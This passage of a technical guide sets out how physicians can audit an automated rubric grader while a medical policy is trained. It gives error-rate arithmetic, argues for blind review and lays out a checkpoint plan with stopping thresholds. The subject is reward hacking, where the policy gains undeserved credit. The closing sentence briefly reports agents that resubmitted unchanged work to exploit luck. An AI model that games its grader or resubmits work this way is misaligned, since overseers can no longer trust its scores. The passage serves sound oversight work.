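Suppose 5% of the grader's credits are undeserved and a physician judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time. The physician will rightly reject 4.5% of the credits and wrongly reject 9.5%, so the measured rate of undeserved credits is 14%. If two physicians check each credit, a third decides when they disagree, and their mistakes are independent, the measured rate falls to 7.5%. The third physician is needed for only 18% of the criteria, so each criterion takes about 2.2 readings on average. Using the same time to have single physicians check more criteria would make the estimate more precise, but it would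 still centre on 14% instead of 5%. A second reading doesn't help with mistakes that physicians share.

Readers who estimate an error rate should not see the grader's verdict, because the grader's explanation could persuade them to accept undeserved credits. If 26 of 100 credits are undeserved and readers accept a third of those, they will report about 17. Controlled comparisons of blind and assisted review for rubric grading seem scarce. Assisted review makes more sense for correcting individual grades, where the grader's quotation helps a reader find the relevant sentence quickly.

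The readers' expertise also matters. Based on their RAND tests, Dev and colleagues recommend using automated graders to replace or supplement non-experts in large evaluations. When a lay reader and a good grader disagree about a dose, the lay reader may well be wrong. Lay readers are still useful for spotting problems that require no medical knowledge, such as self-praise, repeated headings or a missing last sentence.

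Experts are harder to replace partway through a run. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, notes that a later round of human evaluation would involve different people and produce different scores, and that an organisation gradually loses access to the original experts. A developer should book the same physicians for the whole run, or have any new ones grade some of the earlier answers first.

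### A plan for one training run

Suppose a developer trains a policy on medical questions for 500 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same 300 test questions. The grader starts with the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 used above, so roughly 10% of the credit it gives is undeserved. The numbers below are illustrative, but the developer should write down the real values before training starts.

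| Check at each checkpoint | By whom | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| One random credited criterion from each of 100 random answers, mixed with 25 rejected criteria | Two physicians who can't see the verdicts, and a third for disagreements | Stop if 19 or more of the 100 credits are undeserved |
| 50 pairs of answers, one from this checkpoint and one from the untrained model, in random order and without the rubric | Physicians, who must choose one | Stop if they prefer the untrained model 35 or more times |
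| 30 whole answers: the ten highest scores, the ten with most disagreement between grader and reference panel, and the ten largest gains | One physician and one lay reader | Pause if three or more share an undeserved habit, and stop if a program finds it in over 5% of all 300 answers |
| All 300 answers | The reference panel, and a program that measures length | Double the targeted sample if the panel's score falls while the grader's rises, or if average length has doubled |

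The rejected criteria in the first row prevent the physicians from guessing that every item was a pass. The limit of 19 comes from the binomial distribution. If the measured rate of undeserved credit stays at 10%, a sample of 100 has a 0.46% chance of reaching 19, so the chance of a false stop across ten checkpoints is at most 4.6%. If the rate rises to 26%, as it does when specificity falls to 0.60, one sample stops the run about 96% of the time. If the rate rises only to 15%, one sample stops the run 16% of the time, so a developer who cares about smaller changes needs more checks.

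The 10% starting rate is hard to meet. If about a quarter of the medical criteria were truly met, the error rates from Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment imply that 18% of the credits given by GPT-OSS-120B before training were undeserved, as were 36% of those given by GPT-4o-mini. A developer using either grader would have to improve it first or knowingly accept a higher limit.

The second row covers what the rubric leaves out. If physicians had no real preference, there would be only a 0.3% chance of them choosing the untrained model in 35 or more of 50 comparisons. If they preferred the untrained model on 78% of questions, as the judges without a rubric did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the rule would stop the run more than nine times in ten. The rule won't detect a decline from a peak as long as the policy remains better than the untrained model. Later in the run, the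 developer can compare against the best earlier checkpoint instead.

These limits allow for ten looks at the data, which ordinary confidence intervals do not. Ameur and colleagues simulated evaluations in which someone recalculated a 95% interval after every result, up to 3,000 times. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the simulations. Intervals designed for continuous checking, which use a betting method like the one for detecting grader drift, contained it at every look in 99.5%, but were wider. Their guarantee applies only to a model that isn't changing, so a developer could use them to stop early when checking a single checkpoint, but not to pool results from ten different policies.

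Human checks take longer than 50 training steps, so training may continue while the physicians read. If the results show that training should stop, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint that passed. Each checkpoint takes about 24 hours of human work, or 240 hours for the run, assuming three minutes per verdict, ten per targeted answer and six per pair, with each targeted answer and pair read once. The chosen checkpoint needs one more sample because the developer picked it partly for its good results. Physicians grade 200 random criteria, both credited and rejected, and the developer uses these grades in prediction-powered inference to estimate the score to report.

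The plan must also forbid drawing another sample after a bad result. If 20% of the credits are undeserved, twice the intended rate, one sample passes 36% of the time, but at least one of three samples passes 74% of the time. A developer who resamples until the run passes is exploiting luck, as the agents did when they resubmitted unchanged work.
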